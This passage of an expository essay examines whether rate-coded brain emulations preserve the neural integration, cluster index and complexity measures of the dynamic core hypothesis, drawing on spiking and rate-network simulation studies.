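We can describe the same 200 milliseconds of activity by listing the milliseconds in which each neuron fired, or by giving only the number of times it fired. Each count can be computed from the neuron's list, but not the reverse, so replacing lists with counts can lower integration but can't raise it.

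The reason is easiest to see if we write integration as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Varley does. For two probability distributions P and Q, this is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

and it measures how well one can tell P from Q. For integration, P is the actual behaviour of the whole system, and Q is what the system would do if every unit kept its own habits but ignored the others. Discarding the same details from both can't make them easier to tell apart, just as two people's handwriting doesn't become easier to distinguish in a blurred photocopy. Mathematicians call this rule the data-processing inequality. It also holds for mutual information, and therefore for C<sub>N</sub>, which is a sum of mutual informations with positive weights.

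Replacing spike trains with spike counts can lose nearly all of the mutual information between two neurons. Over 200 milliseconds, Pair A's spike trains have about 0.48 nats of mutual information in one-millisecond bins, while the counts have about 0.005. From the counts, we can tell that the neurons tend to share spikes, but not which spikes they shared. Pair B loses no information because, once the rate in the window is fixed, the spikes fall at random times that carry no further information about the other neuron.

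The inequality applies to two descriptions of the same stretch of activity. A 200-millisecond window covers a stretch 40 times as long as a five-millisecond window does, so the inequality doesn't prevent Pair B's correlation from being higher in the longer window.

It also does not apply to the cluster index, which is a ratio, because counting spikes can reduce the integration within a subset either more or less than it reduces the subset's mutual information with the outside. For example, four neurons might again average 20 spikes per second. Neurons 1 and 2 share exact coincidences, as in Pair A, and so do neurons 3 and 4. Neurons 1 and 3 share a slow drift, as in Pair B, and neurons 2 and 4 share a separate one. If we describe 200 milliseconds of their activity in one-millisecond bins, the cluster index is about 10 for {1,2} and about 0.02 for {1,3}. If we use spike counts instead, the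 index falls to 0.08 for {1,2} and rises to 2.8 for {1,3}, so neuron 1 is grouped with neuron 3 rather than neuron 2.

This matters more for the dynamic core than a lower total would, because only groups inside the core contribute directly to experience. If the boundary differs between two equally legitimate descriptions of the same brain, we can't determine from the measures alone which groups are in the core.

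Always using the finest description may not settle the matter, because there may be no finest description. Marzen, DeWeese and Crutchfield (2015), in *Time resolution dependence of information measures for spiking neurons*, studied how information measures change with the time resolution of simulated spike trains. For Pair A, narrowing the bins from one millisecond to a tenth of a millisecond raises the mutual information over 200 milliseconds from 0.48 to about 1.2 nats. It would keep rising with still narrower bins, even if no neuron in the brain could respond to such small differences in timing.

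### From counts to expected rates

A rate-coded emulation has no spikes to count. Its units transmit something closer to a neuron's instantaneous, or expected, firing rate. Expected rates aren't a function of the spikes in any single stretch of activity, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit the effect of replacing those spikes with expected rates, and integration can go down or up.

The mutual information falls to zero for Pair A, because each neuron has a constant expected rate of 20 spikes per second. A model that keeps only these rates loses the connection between the neurons, including the trace that remains in the 200-millisecond counts. For Pair B, the two expected rates rise and fall exactly together, so their correlation is 1 and the Gaussian formula gives infinite mutual information.

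| Mutual information over 200 ms, in nats | Spike trains in 1 ms bins | Spike counts | Expected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A: shared spikes | 0.48 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Pair B: shared slow drift | 0.02 | 0.02 | infinite |

The infinite value arises because expected rates leave out the randomness of individual spikes. A rate model can restore some of that randomness with a noise term, such as ξ in the resting-brain model that Lundervold describes. If each rate in Pair B also had independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second, the correlation would fall to 0.5 and the mutual information to 0.14 nats. A designer could get almost any value by adjusting the noise, so the comparison with a brain means little unless the noise matches the brain's own variability.

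A rate model might also capture pair A. If a third neuron drives both members of the pair, both are very likely to fire in the millisecond after it fires, so their expected rates jump together. A unit that passed on these brief jumps would preserve the connection. The jumps disappear only if one averages over them, for example by estimating each rate from many repetitions in which the third neuron fires at different times.

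Fast rates are even more useful because the theory's units are groups of neurons. Suppose two groups contain 100 neurons each, and in windows of a few milliseconds the spike counts of any two neurons have a correlation of 0.02 if they belong to the same group and 0.01 if they don't. These correlations would be hard to detect in single pairs, but adding up the neurons in each group averages out much of their individual randomness, and the correlation between the two group counts is about 0.34. A population rate that updates every few milliseconds would contain most of the information in one group's activity about the timing of the other's. It would not show which neurons had fired together, but the theory doesn't treat those neurons as separate units.

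It is common to calculate these measures for units without spikes. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman tried C<sub>N</sub> on simulated networks with cortex-like wiring, and both Barnett and colleagues and Avena-Koenigsberger and colleagues calculate it for linear networks in which each unit has a continuously varying activity. Barnett and colleagues found an error in the covariance calculation of the 1994 paper, and replaced its step-by-step model with one that runs in continuous time. When the connections are weak and units have no connections to themselves, they obtain approximately

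C<sub>N</sub> ≈ ((n + 1)/48) Σ (C<sub>ij</sub>² + C<sub>ij</sub>C<sub>ji</sub>),

where C<sub>ij</sub> is the strength of the connection from unit i to unit j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different units. The product C<sub>ij</sub>C<sub>ji</sub> is zero unless the connections run both ways. Two connections of equal strength therefore add twice as much complexity if they join the same two units in both directions as they do if they link separate pairs in one direction. This fits the importance that Edelman gave to reentry, and the calculation contains no spikes.

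### Limits of the Gaussian and stationary formulas

The Gaussian formulas depend only on how pairs of units vary together, so they can miss a relation among three or more. Tononi and colleagues give an example with six units, each either on or off. Units 1 and 2 switch at random, and unit 3 is on when exactly one of them is on and off otherwise. Units 4, 5 and 6 follow the same rule. No two units are correlated, so the Gaussian formula gives zero integration. But any two units in a trio determine the third, so the full definition gives each trio an integration of one bit, and an infinite cluster index.

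When spikes are sparse, the Gaussian formula can instead overestimate integration. A neuron firing 20 times a second is silent in 98 per cent of one-millisecond windows, so its spike counts are far from Gaussian. The correlation between the neurons of Pair A is about 0.1 in such windows, for which the formula gives 0.0049 nats. The correct value, calculated from the probabilities of both, one or neither firing, is 0.0024 nats. The formula is much better suited to counts over longer windows or to large groups of neurons, whose summed activity is closer to Gaussian. It is therefore least reliable for single neurons at millisecond resolution, which is where one would look for an effect of spike synchrony.

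All these estimates also assume that the activity is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout the recording. Estimating a covariance matrix requires many samples, and 100 windows of 200 milliseconds take 20 seconds. In that time a dynamic core could have changed its membership dozens of times, so the matrix would be an average over many different cores. A shorter recording would provide fewer windows and so increase the error from chance correlations, which is already large with 100. With that many windows, 20 independent groups would appear to have about one nat of integration, more than twice the true value for the four groups in the earlier example.

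Five-millisecond windows would supply 4,000 samples in the same 20 seconds, but most windows would contain no spikes from a given neuron. Researchers could also repeat a stimulus many times and compare the same moment across repetitions, but this works only if the brain responds in much the same way each time. A simulation is easier to study because researchers can restart it repeatedly from the same state.

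The last difficulty, which more data wouldn't solve, is that these measures detect statistical dependence but can't by themselves identify its cause. As Tononi and colleagues acknowledge, I(X) represents interaction within a system only if the system is isolated or the correlated input from outside stays constant. The neurons of Pair A would have the same mutual information even if they had no connection with each other and no effect on any other cell. To find out whether their coincident spikes matter, one has to move the spikes apart in time and see what changes.

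## Spiking simulations that disturb the timing

It is hard to move spikes apart in time in a living brain. *Informational lesions* (2010), which describes a way of disturbing spike timing with light, notes that ideas about synchrony had been difficult to test experimentally. In a simulation, by contrast, the programmer controls when every spike arrives.

Researchers can jitter spikes in a finished recording or in a running simulation. If a recording contains more coincidences than its jittered copy, the neurons were more closely synchronized than slow changes in their rates would explain. But no neuron received the shifted spikes, so the comparison doesn't show what effect the synchrony had. In a running simulation, the receiving neurons respond to the shifted spikes, so any consistent change in their activity is an effect of the new timing.

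### A jittered model of the visual system

Edelman and Tononi helped carry out a test of the second kind a year before they published the dynamic core hypothesis. In the first part of *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*, Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997) modeled the cat's visual thalamus and cortex with 65,000 spiking neurons. The connections within and between the model's layers produced synchronous rhythms of 20 to 60 cycles per second.

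In the second part, subtitled *The role of neural synchrony tested through perturbations of spike timing*, Lumer and colleagues jittered the spikes to test whether firing rates changed. Jittering doesn't alter how many spikes neurons send, so if the receiving neurons only added up their input over tens of milliseconds, they would fire about as often as before. But in the simulations, synchrony within four milliseconds significantly affected both the rates and the selectivity of responses, meaning how much more strongly a neuron responds to some stimuli than to others, such as a bar at one angle rather than another.

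The effects were clearest in the loops that connect cortical areas with one another and with the thalamus. These loops are the paths of reentry, the connections that matter most to the theory. The result also suggests that this circuit's timing was precise to a few milliseconds, if a change in what the system does means a change in its firing rates. The model's rhythms repeated every 17 to 50 milliseconds, so a rate updated every ten milliseconds could have tracked most of them without capturing timing differences that affected the neurons.

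Kelly (2014) found a related effect using recordings from the visual thalamus of anaesthetized cats. Kelly grouped recorded cells that would probably drive the same cortical neuron and fed their spikes to an integrate-and-fire model neuron, which adds up its input and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Synchrony among the thalamic cells contributed directly to the model neuron's preference for particular orientations. This supports the 1997 finding about selectivity but not the one about loops, because the recorded cells couldn't respond to the model neuron's output.

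### How four milliseconds can matter to a slower neuron

The neurons in the 1997 model had membrane time constants of 8 to 16 milliseconds, meaning that their voltage took that long to lose about 63 per cent of the effect of a brief input. One might expect neurons that retain their input for this long to be insensitive to timing differences of four milliseconds.

A simple calculation suggests why it doesn't. Suppose a neuron has a time constant of 12 milliseconds, each incoming spike raises its voltage by one millivolt, and it fires when the voltage is 18 millivolts above its resting level. If 20 spikes arrive together, the voltage rises by 20 millivolts and the neuron fires. If the same spikes arrive evenly over four milliseconds, the effect of the early ones has partly faded by the time the last one arrives, so the voltage peaks at 17 millivolts and the neuron doesn't fire. With time constants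 of 8 and 16 milliseconds, the peaks would be 15.7 and 17.7 millivolts, so the neuron wouldn't fire anywhere in that range.

The spread lowers this neuron's peak voltage by only 15 per cent, which matters because the neuron is close to its threshold. With 30 incoming spikes instead of 20, it would fire with or without the spread. The effect of jitter therefore depends on how strongly the neurons are driven, and a circuit with stronger connections or more background input might tolerate more jitter than the 1997 model did.

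Loops can make a small effect larger. If jitter removed a tenth of the spikes in a volley on each 25-millisecond trip round a loop, only 43 per cent would be left after 200 milliseconds. So a process lasting hundreds of milliseconds can be more sensitive to timing than any single step in it. This may be why Lumer and colleagues saw the clearest effects in loops.

### From firing rates to integration

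Lumer and colleagues measured rates and selectivity but not integration or complexity, whose changes can't be inferred from those measurements. Integration depends on the correlations between units. If jitter multiplied every group's rate by 0.7, fluctuations included, the correlations and the integration would stay the same.

If jitter instead weakened one group's influence on another, integration could fall steeply. For example, halving the correlation between two groups from 0.6 to 0.3 would reduce their integration from 0.223 to 0.047 nats.

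Complexity could also rise, because groups that all follow one rhythm duplicate much of one another's activity, and jitter that broke up the rhythm might make their activity differ more. The loss of selectivity would tend to lower complexity, because neurons that respond alike to every stimulus have fewer distinct joint patterns. We can't tell from the 1997 results which effect would be stronger.

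The experiment strengthens the view that synchrony is a means of integration. In this model, synchrony changed how effectively neurons drove one another, the role Tononi later suggested for it when discussing minicolumns. The experiment also rules out the simplest argument for slow rates, that neurons average their input over tens of milliseconds and so can't be affected by anything faster.

### Writing synchrony into a rate model

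A supporter of rate-coded emulation can accept all this and reply that a rate model's equations could include the effect by making a group's output depend on the synchrony of its input as well as the strength. That is reasonable, but the model then needs some way to represent synchrony.

Population rates that update every millisecond already contain much of this information as brief peaks. A model that updates only every 50 milliseconds needs extra variables, perhaps one for the synchrony within each group and one for each pair of groups whose volleys might arrive together. A thousand groups form 499,500 pairs. The model also needs rules for how these variables change over time, because a fixed correction, fitted once to a spiking simulation, would fail whenever a new stimulus or a shift of attention changed the amount of synchrony.

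An emulation of the second sort would transmit no individual spikes, but it would not run on firing rates alone, because its units would also exchange values for synchrony. Whether it counts as rate-coded depends partly on how the term is defined. More importantly, someone would have to discover those rules, most likely by studying a system with spikes.

A fast update isn't enough if the units respond slowly. Maršálek, Koch and Maunsell (1997), in *On the relationship between synaptic input and spike output jitter*, report that when a macaque sees a stimulus, firing rates rise as sharply at later stages of the visual cortex as at earlier ones. Passing a continuous average rate from one layer to the next would blur the onset. If each stage smoothed its input with a time constant of ten milliseconds, the response would be spread with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds after nine stages.

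Jittering flattens brief peaks in the population rate and also separates the spikes of particular neurons, so it can't show which of these changes matters. A simulation could instead randomly reassign each group's spikes, within every millisecond, to neurons in the same group. This would remove the information about which neurons had fired but leave the population rate unchanged. If a network kept its integration and complexity after this reassignment but lost them after jittering, then fast population rates would carry what it needed and slow ones wouldn't.

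### One extra spike among a million neurons

In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) simulated a million neurons of 22 basic types, joined by almost half a billion synapses. They took the long-distance wiring from a scan of a human brain, the local wiring from the visual cortex of cats, and the responses of single neurons from recordings in rats. Signals took up to 20 milliseconds to travel along the longest fibres. The model ran on 60 processors and took a minute to simulate one second of activity.

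At first the network fell silent within seconds of starting, so Izhikevich and Edelman made each synapse release a little transmitter at random, about once a second, while the synapses changed according to the order in which the neurons on either side fired. After half an hour of simulated time they switched off the random releases, and the activity continued without outside input or noise.

They ran this noiseless network for another half hour, then ran it twice from its final state, adding one spike to one neuron in the frontal cortex in the second run. The two runs looked alike at first, but the extra spike caused some neurons to fire extra spikes and others to miss spikes, until the activity of every neuron had changed. On average, the total electrical activity took 400 milliseconds to diverge by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the type and location of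 the neuron made no significant difference. A single small input to a neuron, too weak to count as a spike, took longer to spread and often had no effect at all.

Izhikevich and Edelman offer two opposite interpretations without choosing between them. One is that individual spikes are too volatile to matter, so only the statistics of firing patterns should count. The other is that every spike helps to determine the state of the brain. The two are compatible because they concern different things. Cutting a deck of cards one card deeper before a deal changes every hand but not the chance of a pair. Likewise, an extra spike changes the network's trajectory, the exact sequence of states it goes through. It needn't change the network's statistical structure, which is how often the various states occur and how strongly the regions depend on one another.

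Integration, the cluster index and C<sub>N</sub> all describe statistical structure. Two runs of the same network can differ in every spike and still have the same values, unless the extra spike tips the network into a different regime, such as silence. Izhikevich and Edelman compared their runs moment by moment, not by their correlations or complexity, so their result doesn't show that a core would depend on single spikes. But timing precision does need a careful definition. If any difference in the trajectory counted, even the smallest shift that made a neuron fire or miss a spike would matter, and no emulation of this network could be precise enough. Even a spiking emulation would be bound to get at least one spike wrong, and would then depart from the original brain within half a second.

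The sensitivity may also be greater in the model than in a brain. The review *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* (2022) lists this sensitivity among the model's shortcomings. The model's neurons have an average of fewer than 500 synapses each, far fewer than real cortical neurons, so each connection probably has more influence. Izhikevich and Edelman also removed all noise for this test, whereas a real brain constantly receives sensory input and random disturbances that would hide the effect of one spike. However, the divergence became faster as they made the network larger.

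### Spikes that leave separately and arrive together

Other features of the million-neuron model are harder to reconcile with an account based on firing rates alone. Each neuron has several compartments that represent the branches of its dendrites, the fibres that receive most of its input. If three or four strong synapses on the same compartment are active together, they can set off a local spike, which may travel to the cell body and make the whole neuron fire. The same inputs are less effective when they reach different compartments. The neuron's response therefore depends on which inputs coincide, not just on how many there are.

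The spikes have to arrive at the same time, though they may leave at different times. Izhikevich and Edelman explain that the learning rule favours connections that produce polychronous activity, in which neurons fire in a fixed time pattern but not simultaneously.

Suppose neurons A, B and C belong to one group, and their spikes take 12, 7 and 2 milliseconds to reach the same branch of a target neuron. If A fires first, B five milliseconds later and C five milliseconds after that, all three spikes arrive at once and may set off a local spike. If they fire in the reverse order at the same intervals, their spikes arrive ten milliseconds apart. The group's population rate is the same in both cases, even when measured in one-millisecond steps. A model with one rate per group therefore could not distinguish the two sequences, but a model with a separate, rapidly varying rate for each neuron could.

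Here, even a fast population rate leaves out something that affects other neurons. How often this matters at the scale of a core is unknown. The learning rule used spike order to build the connections, but Izhikevich and Edelman didn't jitter spike times in the finished network to test whether it still needed the precise patterns to sustain its activity.

The simulations did show that activity in distant regions could be related without a shared fast rhythm. Strong gamma rhythms of 40 to 50 cycles per second arose locally, but they were out of step with one another and largely cancelled out when averaged over about a centimetre. The simulated brain-scan signals still showed groups of regions whose activity rose and fell in opposition. Those fluctuations took ten to a hundred seconds per cycle, which is much too slow for a dynamic core, so they are only weak evidence that a core could do without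 gamma synchrony between areas.

### Complexity in networks of spiking neurons

Shanahan (2008), in *On the Dynamical Complexity of Small-World Networks of Spiking Neurons*, comes closer to measuring what the theory requires. His networks had 800 excitatory neurons, divided into eight clusters of 100 or ten of 80, and 200 inhibitory ones. Each excitatory neuron began with connections to 16 others in its own cluster. He then redirected each of these connections to another cluster with probability *p*, between 0 and 0.15, and ran 1,000 networks for 60 seconds each.

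He reduced each cluster's spikes to a series of average firing rates, using a 50-millisecond window that moved forward in 20-millisecond steps. The rates drifted too much for his statistical method, so he used the change from each step to the next.

His main measure was causal density, the proportion of ordered pairs of clusters in which the past of one cluster helps to predict the other beyond what the past of all the remaining clusters predicts. Causal density is low both when the clusters are independent and when they all do the same thing. The predictions used ten earlier steps, or 200 milliseconds, which is about the timescale of a dynamic core. In the eight-cluster networks, causal density peaked at about 0.38, or about 21 of the 56 possible pairs, when *p* was near 0.05.

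Shanahan also calculated an approximation to C<sub>N</sub> from the same series. It was low in the networks with high causal density and increased only once the clusters began to synchronize. He attributes this to C<sub>N</sub> comparing the clusters at the same moment, which misses influences that take time to arrive. The choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the choice of window. A rate-coded emulation could match a brain's C<sub>N</sub> but lack the delayed interactions that causal density detects, or it could have those interactions but not match the brain's C<sub>N</sub>.

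Each cluster's activity in these networks rose and fell about four times a second, and more connections between clusters synchronized these slow waves. Once synchrony passed a moderate level, causal density fell as synchrony increased. This fits the evidence from seizures, but it doesn't apply to spikes that coincide within a few milliseconds, because averaging over the 50-millisecond windows had already removed that timing.

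Shanahan found high causal density in slow rates, so such rates can reveal complex interactions in a spiking network. But spikes produced those rates, and a network that exchanged only rates might behave differently. The connections in his model were so strong that one spike could usually start a chain reaction in a cluster. When *p* is 0.05, only about 80 of the 1,600 excitatory connections into a cluster of 100 neurons come from other clusters, so a few well-timed spikes can revive a cluster that has gone quiet. A rate unit would instead receive a small, smooth input. Without added noise, it might revive at the same point in every cycle or never, and either would change the relations between clusters.

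Barranca (2025), in *Distance-dependent connectivity in the brain facilitates high dynamical and structural complexity*, also used spiking neurons, in this case integrate-and-fire ones. The model has nine regions of 100 neurons on a square grid, and neurons are more likely to be connected if their regions are close together. But Barranca calculated complexity from each region's average membrane voltage, not from spikes or firing rates. The voltage was not averaged over a time window, although a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds already smooths it.

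This measure, which Barranca calls dynamical complexity, was highest when connections reached over intermediate distances. At those distances, some neurons in different regions fired in synchrony while others fired independently. Complexity was low with very short connections, which left the regions almost unrelated, and moderate with very long ones, which synchronized the whole network. The moderate value is hard to interpret because the calculation assumes Gaussian activity, which the synchronized network didn't have.

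Barranca also estimated complexity from the connections alone, using an approximation that Barnett and colleagues derived for linear networks without spikes, whose activity Barranca compares to a noisy Wilson–Cowan rate model. The spiking network's complexity peaked at connection distances where the estimate was also high, though the two didn't match exactly. This is encouraging for rate models because it suggests that the wiring between regions determines much of the complexity whether or not the units spike. But the estimate assumes weak connections between regions, and the two kinds of network could have similar peaks and still differ in complexity at other settings.

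### Combining jitter with complexity

Lumer and colleagues jittered spikes and measured rates, while Shanahan and Barranca measured complexity without disturbing the spike times. None of them jittered the spikes of a running network and then recalculated its integration or complexity, which would be the most direct test of whether a core depends on precise timing.

Such a test could start with a spiking network that has high complexity and jitter its spikes by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 milliseconds in separate runs. Jitter can lower firing rates, so a drop in complexity might only reflect a quieter network. To rule this out, the researchers would also need runs in which they adjusted the background input to restore the original average rates. They would have to compare the statistics of many runs, since displacing even one spike can change a run's trajectory. They would also have to calculate complexity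 in both short and long windows, because jitter is bound to reduce the millisecond coincidences that short windows detect. A fall in the complexity of slow rates would be more informative, because it would mean that precise timing had helped to produce relations lasting hundreds of milliseconds.

The result would depend on the network. Shanahan's model has random connection delays of 1 to 20 milliseconds, and no learning rule has adjusted the connections to one another, so spikes that leave a cluster together already arrive scattered. A few more milliseconds of jitter would probably change little. The 1997 model would be a harder test of whether firing rates alone are enough, because its loops were sensitive to timing differences of four milliseconds.

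## Networks of rate units with reentrant connections

Jittering the spikes in a network can show what it loses without precise timing. Another test is to build a network whose units have only firing rates, connect them in both directions, and see whether a functional cluster of high complexity forms. Edelman's group built models close to this, but the units of its robot Darwin VIII transmitted more than firing rates.

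### What the units transmitted in the Edelman group's models

*Reentry and the problem of integrating multiple cortical areas* (Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, 1992) describes a simulation of nine areas of the visual cortex, along with systems for reward and movement. According to *Visual binding, reentry, and neuronal synchrony in a physically situated brain-based device*, by Seth, McKinstry and colleagues, the model learned to make simulated eye movements towards preferred objects, and its reentrant connections helped it tell apart several objects in a scene. This appears to be the nine-area model that Tononi later cited for the timescale of the core. In the model he cited, correlated firing took at least 80 milliseconds to develop.

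The objects in that model came from a small, fixed set and were all the same size. Seth and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they built Darwin VIII, a wheeled robot with a camera and two microphones. Its simulated nervous system had 28 areas, 53,450 units and about 1.7 million connections. They used a tone to train the robot to turn towards one target, such as a red diamond. It then had to ignore a green diamond and a red square, each of which shared a feature with the target.

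The patent on the robot, *Mobile Brain-Based Device for Use in a Real World Environment* (2009), specifies two numbers for each unit, a firing rate and a phase. The firing rate was the average activity of about 100 neurons over about 100 milliseconds, and the phase was the timing of that activity relative to other units. Units with similar phases counted as firing in synchrony. Connections near the sensors and the wheels passed on only the rate, while the rest passed on both. When the robot looked at a red diamond, the units that responded to its colour and shape shared one phase, and the units that responded to a green diamond shared another.

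Darwin VIII was therefore not a pure rate network. Its designers added the phase because a slow rate contains no information about synchrony, and simulating the spikes would have taken too much computing time. Edelman was one of the designers, so he evidently thought that one could model reentry and synchrony without spikes, but this doesn't show that he thought slow rates were enough.

The patent includes a network of three units, two of which receive a steady input without a phase and drive the third. All three settle on the same phase within ten cycles of the simulation when reentrant connections link them, and never do otherwise. If each cycle stood for the 100 milliseconds over which a unit's rate is averaged, ten cycles would last a second, which is rather long for a dynamic core. But a cycle is a step in a program, and the designers choose how much time it represents.

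Seth and colleagues also removed reentrant connections from the robot, and it could no longer discriminate reliably. They concluded that the task required both reentry and synchronization. The evidence for reentry is stronger, because removing a connection eliminates its effects on both rates and phases. One could test synchrony separately by keeping the connections but having them transmit only rates.

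*Temporal sequence learning in winner-take-all networks of spiking neurons* describes a later brain-based device that used spiking units instead of rate units, with 484 in its input area and 2,000 in each of two cortical areas. That is less than a tenth as many units as Darwin VIII had, although each unit in Darwin VIII represented a whole group of neurons.

### From connections to complexity

In the 1994 paper that introduced C<sub>N</sub>, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman simulated cortical areas to study which kinds of wiring produce high complexity. They found high values when connections were dense, strong local connections formed neuronal groups, the connections between groups were patchy, and many of those connections ran in both directions. The cortex has these features, and a modeller can give them to rate units as easily as to spiking ones.

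Tononi, Sporns and Edelman also considered a linear network in which each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the other units' activities plus random noise. Barnett and Buckley (2009), in *Neural complexity and structural connectivity*, worked out C<sub>N</sub> for a version of this network that runs in continuous time. Its rule is

dX = −X(**1** − C) dt + dW.

X lists the units' activities as deviations from their averages, C holds the connection strengths, **1** is the identity matrix, and dW is random noise, independent for each unit. The equation is a continuous-time counterpart of the resting-brain rule that Lundervold describes, so its units also send no spikes.

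The pushes are independent, but their effects are not. A push to one unit reaches its neighbours through the connections and, if the connections run both ways, comes back. Over time the covariances settle at values where the losses balance the new input:

2Ω = **1** + C<sup>T</sup>Ω + ΩC.

C<sup>T</sup> is C with its rows and columns exchanged. This equation gives the covariance matrix Ω, from which the Gaussian formulas give the integration, the cluster index and C<sub>N</sub>.

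When two units drive each other with a strength of 0.6, each has a variance of 0.781 and their covariance is 0.469, so their correlation is 0.6 and their integration is 0.223 nats. Removing the return connection, so that only one unit drives the other, lowers the correlation to 0.28 and reduces the integration by more than four fifths, to 0.040 nats.

A slightly larger network can reproduce the earlier example of four groups in two closely correlated pairs, with the same cluster index and C<sub>N</sub>, if its reciprocal connections are about 0.595 within each pair and 0.025 between the pairs. So a network whose units exchange only continuous activities can form functional clusters and be complex by the theory's own measures. Four units are not a dynamic core, but the calculation does not limit the number of units.

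Barnett and Buckley's approximation for weak connections makes larger networks manageable, but it is less accurate when some connections are strong. In the four-unit network, it gives 0.30 nats for their version of C<sub>N</sub>, whose correct value is 0.374. Barnett and colleagues later found that, after single and reciprocal connections, the next contribution comes from two arrangements of three units: a loop in which each unit drives the next, and an arrangement in which one unit drives a second both directly and through a third. They expect longer cycles to matter less and less.

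These results depend on continuous time. Suppose the two units instead updated in steps, each taking 0.6 of the other's previous value, adding new noise, and keeping none of its own activity. Their simultaneous activities would be uncorrelated, because each unit would depend on the other's past and not on its present. Integration calculated from simultaneous values would therefore be zero despite the strong connections, although each unit's activity would still have a correlation of 0.6 with the other's previous value. Barnett and colleagues rejected the step-by-step model partly because its conclusions probably conflict with what C<sub>N</sub> was meant to capture. A rate-coded emulation with coarse time steps could likewise score low because of its update rule.

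### A slow process made of fast units

Linear rate networks can also have an integration time of hundreds of milliseconds, even if every unit responds quickly. Suppose a network has 20 units, each with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, so that a unit on its own loses most of a disturbance in that time. If every unit drives each of the other 19 with a strength of 0.05, a disturbance they all share feeds back at 0.95 of its strength. It then fades with a time constant of 10 / (1 − 0.95), or 200 milliseconds.

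If the units start out independent and are then connected, integration rises to 0.4 nats after 10 milliseconds, 3.6 after 100 and 4.8 after 200, before settling at 5.4. The units need a few hundred milliseconds of reentrant exchange to become integrated. Since they do not spike, an integration time in this range is very weak evidence about whether a system uses spikes.

The slow build-up depends on finely tuned connection strengths. If every connection were 6 per cent stronger, the feedback would exceed 1 and activity in the linear model would grow without limit. Real neurons can't fire infinitely fast, so a brain in that condition might settle at a high rate or start to oscillate, which a linear model couldn't describe. Slow synapses would be a less fragile way to get the same timescale.

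### Why the network needs noise

If we remove the random pushes from any of these stable networks, the activities settle to their averages and stay there. The network is then at a fixed point, and because the units' rates no longer change, they cannot vary together.

If every unit stays in one state, each unit and the whole network have zero entropy, so the integration and the mutual information are also zero. The cluster index then becomes zero divided by zero. The Gaussian formulas cannot be used either, because every variance is zero and there are no correlations to calculate. Even a brain model with a trillion reciprocal connections would have no measurable integration if its units never changed state.

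This is a problem for emulations because many rate models leave out noise. Averaging over many neurons smooths out their random fluctuations, and a modeller who wants the average behaviour has little reason to add them back. The resulting network could respond sensibly to a picture but have no variation to measure while the picture stays the same.

In the four-unit network the complexity is 0.523 nats for any amount of noise above zero, however small. If all the pushes became ten times weaker, every variance and covariance would fall to a hundredth of its value, but the correlations would stay the same, and so would the integration and C<sub>N</sub>. It would be odd if consciousness depended on fluctuations of a billionth of a spike per second. In practice the fluctuations have to be large enough to detect. If the recording equipment added independent noise as large as the fluctuations, a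 correlation of 0.6 would be measured as 0.3.

Rates can also vary without noise. A changing scene makes them vary, but units can then be correlated because they receive the same input rather than because they interact. Nonlinear rate networks with strong connections can fluctuate irregularly on their own, as the spiking network of Izhikevich and Edelman did without outside input or noise. An experimenter can also impose the variation. Tononi's Φ depends on what would happen if one part of the system were forced into many different states, so a network at a fixed point could have no measurable integration but a high Φ. A supporter of a noiseless emulation could therefore argue that it has the required interactions even though its activity doesn't show them. Tononi's later theory supports this argument better than the 1998 hypothesis does, because the hypothesis describes a cluster that actually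 becomes integrated over hundreds of milliseconds.

### Noise that reproduces the covariances of spikes

A fair comparison with a brain requires a rule that ties the noise in a rate network to the neurons' activity. Grytskyy, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2013) derived such a rule in *A unified view on weakly correlated recurrent networks* by working out when a spiking network and a noisy rate network have the same covariances.

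They started with Hawkes processes, model neurons that fire at random. Each incoming spike briefly raises or lowers the neuron's chance of firing, and the chance then returns to its base value. The matching rate network follows

r(t) = h ∗ w[r(t − d) + x(t − d)].

Here r is the list of rates, w holds the connection strengths, d is the time a signal takes to arrive, and h ∗ means that the receiving unit smooths its input over the recent past. The noise x, which represents the randomness of a real neuron's spikes, is added to each unit's output, so other units receive the rate plus the noise.

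The covariances of the rate network obey the equation

c(τ) = (h<sub>d</sub> ∗ w c)(τ) + D,

in which c(τ) gives the covariance between every pair of units when one looks at the second unit τ milliseconds before the first. The first term is the covariance that arrives through the connections, with h<sub>d</sub> combining the smoothing and the delay, and D is the strength of each unit's own noise. The spike trains of the Hawkes processes obey the same equation, except that D contains their average firing rates. So the two networks have identical covariances if they have the same connections and if the strength of each unit's noise equals the firing rate of the neuron it replaces.

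The match holds for every delay τ, including delays of a millisecond, so spike counts and summed rates have the same covariances in windows of any length. The Gaussian versions of integration, the cluster index and C<sub>N</sub> depend only on those covariances, so they also agree. Coincident spikes like those of Pair A can also have a counterpart in the rate network, where the noisy output of one unit reaches two others at the same moment.

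It is debatable whether such a network still uses a rate code, because its units send no spikes but their output is about as irregular as a spike train. Grytskyy and colleagues generate the noise by randomly adding or subtracting a fixed amount at each time step. For a unit that replaces a neuron firing 20 times a second, in a simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, that amount is 447 spikes per second. The unit therefore sends either 467 or −427, and a negative firing rate has no physical meaning. A spike train described in the same way would be 10,000 in the few steps that contain a spike and zero in all the others, with the same average and almost exactly the same spread.

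The noisy signal is much easier to interpret for groups of neurons. The variance of the noise in a group average falls in proportion to the number of neurons, so if 100 neurons each fire 20 times a second, their average rate in a five-millisecond window is typically within about 6 spikes per second of 20. Counting the spikes of a real group would show the same variation. Since the theory's units are neuronal groups, r + x can be the group's population rate, provided the emulation updates it every few milliseconds.

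The messages a computer sends also don't reliably show whether an emulation uses rates or spikes, which depends on the variables of its model. Grytskyy and colleagues simulated binary neurons, which are either on or off, in software designed for spiking networks. The software sent one "spike" when a neuron switched off and two at once when it switched on. These events only reported changes of state and did not correspond to action potentials.

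### When the covariances match

The match is exact for Hawkes processes as long as the inputs never push a neuron's chance of firing below zero, which is always true if all the connections are excitatory. For other neurons it is an approximation. Grytskyy and colleagues applied this approximation to leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which gradually lose the input they have added up, and in simulations the covariances agreed well with those of the rate network.

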